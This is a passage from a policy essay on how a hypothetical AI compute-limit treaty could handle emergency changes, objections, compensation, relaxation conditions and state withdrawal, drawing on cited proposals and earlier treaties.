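A temporary power can cover that gap if it ends automatically. Under English public health law, for example, ministers can impose restrictions immediately, but these lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses of Parliament approve them. The House of Commons approved England's first COVID-19 lockdown rules on 4 May 2020, more than five weeks after they took effect. Once a government has acted in an emergency, legislators may feel they have little choice but to agree.

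The stricter AI drafts allow emergency changes for 30 days but do not limit their size or prevent their repetition. A treaty could fix both problems, for example by letting the official in charge lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten and forbidding a second emergency change on the same subject within a year unless the parties had confirmed the first. It should not let the official raise the threshold, because waiting 30 days to resume training is unlikely to cause a disaster.

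A pause would cost a developer relatively little. If 1,000 H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each, leaving them idle for 30 days costs about $1.4 million. Rivals would have to stop too, so the developer would not fall behind unless somebody cheated. The treaty could provide for repaying these costs if the parties later refused to confirm the change.

The drawback is that if the confirming vote fails, the old limit returns and a dangerous training run may continue. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the rules in a chip would instead expire after perhaps three months, and the chip would lock unless the approvers had signed new ones. That is safer if talks collapse, but an approver could threaten to shut down everyone else's chips, especially if it had secretly found a way to keep its own running. They propose letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. Returning to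 the old limit is easier to justify by prior consent, because states accepted that limit when they joined.

### Objections with an equivalent measure

If a general limit burdens one state unusually heavily, the treaty could let that state object on narrow grounds and propose an equivalent safeguard for independent reviewers to assess. The South Pacific fisheries commission has a procedure like this.

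One of the 12 smaller objectors might want to train a medical model that needs more than 10^24 FLOP. It could offer to train it in another country's monitored data centre, using only approved data, with inspectors able to stop the run. Scher and colleagues' proposal allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, but technical staff decide whether to grant them, and the United States or China can veto the decision. With a review panel, a state could win an exception even if neither power wanted to grant it.

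The new limit should apply while the panel considers the case. The panel that heard Ecuador's fishing dispute took 41 days. In that time, 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is more than even the old limit allows. If an objection suspended the new limit, a state could file an objection with no chance of success and finish its training run before the panel ruled.

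Reviewers would find it harder to judge equivalence for AI than for fish. A fisheries panel can compare two catches in tonnes, but there is no common unit for the risk of a training run, and a model trained for medicine may acquire other abilities. A mistaken exemption could also be impossible to reverse if somebody copied the model. Large states would probably refuse to show their most secret projects to three outsiders, so the procedure would be more useful to the 12 smaller objectors than to the large one.

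### Compensation and access to benefits

A limit can benefit the world and still leave one state worse off. Paying that state answers the objection that the majority gets safety at the minority's expense. The Montreal Protocol also gives developing countries some protection if the money does not arrive. Under Article 5, a country that cannot comply because it has not received enough funding or technology can notify the secretariat. The parties must then decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against the country until they have decided.

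Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Governments might also buy chips that their owners could no longer use as planned. At Scher and colleagues' 2025 price, 10,000 H100 chips would cost around $310 million. The parties could afford that but could hardly compensate a leading AI power for a lost military advantage.

States that accept AI limits in exchange for future benefits also have to trust the states that promise those benefits. *Treaty-Following AI* lists enforcing such promises over time as one of the political obstacles to AI agreements. A leading state may promise to share access while it needs other states' votes, then stop sharing once its lead has grown. Payment in advance would reduce this risk. So would building data centres in the recipient countries, although those countries could then seize the chips and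 use them for prohibited training.

Compensation can encourage states to object to get paid. To prevent this, the treaty could set a compensation formula before the vote and pay every state that bears the same cost, however it voted. This is more expensive than paying only a few opponents, but it avoids penalizing governments for supporting the limit.

### Should relaxing a limit be harder than tightening it?

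A limit that is too strict delays useful technology, while one that is too loose might allow irreversible harm. This suggests that relaxing a limit should require a larger majority than tightening it. But if 31 of a treaty's 60 parties could tighten a limit and 45 had to agree to relax it, 16 states could keep a limit that the other 44 considered pointless.

Lowering a compute threshold can leave a rule just as strict as before. If developers need a sixth as much compute as last year to reach the same capability, dividing the threshold by six keeps the permitted capability about the same. A state that accepted the original limit has little reason to object to this kind of change, so a two-thirds vote based on the panel's estimate may be enough. A change that reduces the permitted capability takes away something the state had when it joined, so it should require more support, perhaps three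 quarters of all parties and three of the four large holders. Raising the permitted capability could require the same majority, since it would expose states to risks they had not accepted.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", under which rules could only become more permissive. States would start with a very strict limit, perhaps after a serious accident, and then add exceptions for uses they had found safe. This fits prior consent better than any other arrangement, because no state could face a stricter rule than the one it had accepted. But governments would have to agree to severe restrictions at the start. If better algorithms made training below the original limit dangerous, a ratchet would also prevent the parties from lowering it.

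### Finke on when limits should end

Finke calls a test for raising the compute limit a "relaxation condition". Older treaties offer little guidance on such conditions. Finke looked at arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified when its purpose had been achieved and the whole treaty should end. Their exit rules mostly cover a single state that wants to leave.

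Finke rates seven possible conditions on four criteria. In order of importance, these are whether the condition accurately reflects the danger, how much sovereignty it preserves, whether states can verify it, and whether it has worked before. The ratings are Finke's own judgements.

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
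| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Deciding the condition later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

Some of these conditions would give a state or company a reason to manipulate them. If the limit could rise only after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. If it could rise only after a global AI project had started, a state whose participation was essential could prevent the increase by refusing to join.

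Finke recommends limiting compute for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

A state would thus know how long its first commitment lasted, and could judge the relaxation conditions once there was more evidence. But the extension also needs agreement, so a state that wanted to resume unrestricted training could reject both the conditions and the extension, and wait for the treaty to expire. Finke suggests that a designated subset of signatories could approve the next phase instead. That would remove the veto but let some states decide for the rest, so membership in the subset would be as contentious as any amendment rule. If the subset consisted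 of the four large holders in the hypothetical treaty, they could end the limits over the objections of the other 56 states.

### If an outvoted state wants to leave

The prior consent argument assumes that an outvoted state can leave, but a treaty against catastrophic AI depends on every capable state staying within the limit. In the hypothetical treaty, the large objector could withdraw because of the new limit and then train without any limit, which would leave the other 59 parties less safe than before the vote.

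Some existing treaties let states leave easily, while others make exit very slow. Huikuri (2023) notes that a member can leave the IMF at any time, but the Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawals for its first three years. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

#### Allow exit on short notice

Finke would let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, on four months' notice. The main scenario is that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that *Exit, No Exit* studied (Koremenos and Nau, 2010).

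A four-month notice period for withdrawal would also help an outvoted state if the treaty left five months between a proposal's circulation and its entry into force. A government that gave notice within about four weeks of seeing the proposal could leave before the change took effect. However, it would have to decide before the vote, and disliking a proposal might not count as an extraordinary event that allows withdrawal.

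This answer preserves most of the prior consent argument, but it concedes that the treaty can only delay a determined state. It then has to make staying worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two rival powers. Staying in the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning an AI race is worth *W*. Losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first state to defect wins if it does not, a state does better by staying when:

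*W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* < 1

With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, a state should stay unless *q* is above 74 percent. The model is about secret violations, but it can also describe open withdrawal. Notice of withdrawal gives rivals time to respond, so *q* might be close to 50 percent, which would make leaving worth 0.675. The state would stay if membership were worth 1, leave if an amendment reduced that value to 0.6, and stay if compensation then raised it to 0.7. The result depends heavily on *W*, since a government that valued victory at 2.5 would leave even without the amendment.

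An international organisation can often survive a member's withdrawal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that there is any general link between withdrawals and the death of organisations. But if one of an AI treaty's 60 members left and built the system the treaty was meant to prevent, the treaty would fail even if it kept its staff, its budget and the other 59 members.

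#### Make exit slow or costly

A longer notice period gives the remaining states more time to negotiate or prepare. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice and the surrender of large chip clusters, and they also mention stronger barriers to withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's data centres, or states could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if a member left.

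These measures make the ban more credible, but they weaken the evidence of consent. If a state would lose its chips by leaving, its decision to stay does not show that it accepts the new limit. The switches could also deter governments from joining, because a rival might use them in an unrelated dispute.

#### Let the state return to the old limit

The treaty could allow a state to reject the new limit but not the one it accepted when it joined. In the hypothetical treaty, the large objector could continue to train up to 10^25 FLOP but would have no right to exceed that. This would bind the state only to what it agreed to. But the majority could not hold it to a lower limit, and the old limit would become more dangerous each year as technology improves.

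Whether an exemption is better than a binding vote depends on how likely the objecting state is to leave the treaty. Suppose the danger is 0 if the state complies with the new limit, 1 if it is exempted and trains up to the old limit, and *x* if it leaves and trains without any limit. The binding vote is safer only if the chance of departure is below 1/*x*. If unlimited training is five times as dangerous as training at the old limit, that chance must be below 20 percent. Negotiators could not know these values precisely, but before denying a state an exemption, they could ask whether it was more likely to comply or leave.

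#### Fix the term

A treaty could prohibit withdrawal for several years and then require each state to renew its membership. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, bound its five parties until the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty then ended for all of them.

With a fixed term, a state knows how long a majority can bind it and gets a regular chance to reconsider. But the ban may end on a known date before anyone has solved the safety problem, and states and companies could prepare to resume training on that day. A five-year term therefore works best if governments expect to learn a lot in that time.

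#### Prohibit exit

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could build frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from nuclear agreements. But Finke considers withdrawal only as protection against outsiders. A state may also want to leave because the other members have changed its obligations, even if every capable country has joined.

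The general law of treaties would do little to help such a state. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances. That seems doubtful, because the International Court of Justice has never released a state from a treaty on this ground, and the parties to an AI agreement would surely have foreseen that outsiders might catch up.

A permanent ban thus needs a justification other than prior consent. The most plausible one is that no state has the right to expose everyone else to a serious risk of extinction. If that is correct, the duty not to create such a risk applies equally to states that never joined, and voting only helps to decide where the limit should be. This justification is only as strong as the evidence of danger. It could support a permanent ban on training that most governments and independent experts considered potentially catastrophic,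 but not locking states into reporting rules, testing standards or a low threshold chosen mainly as a precaution.
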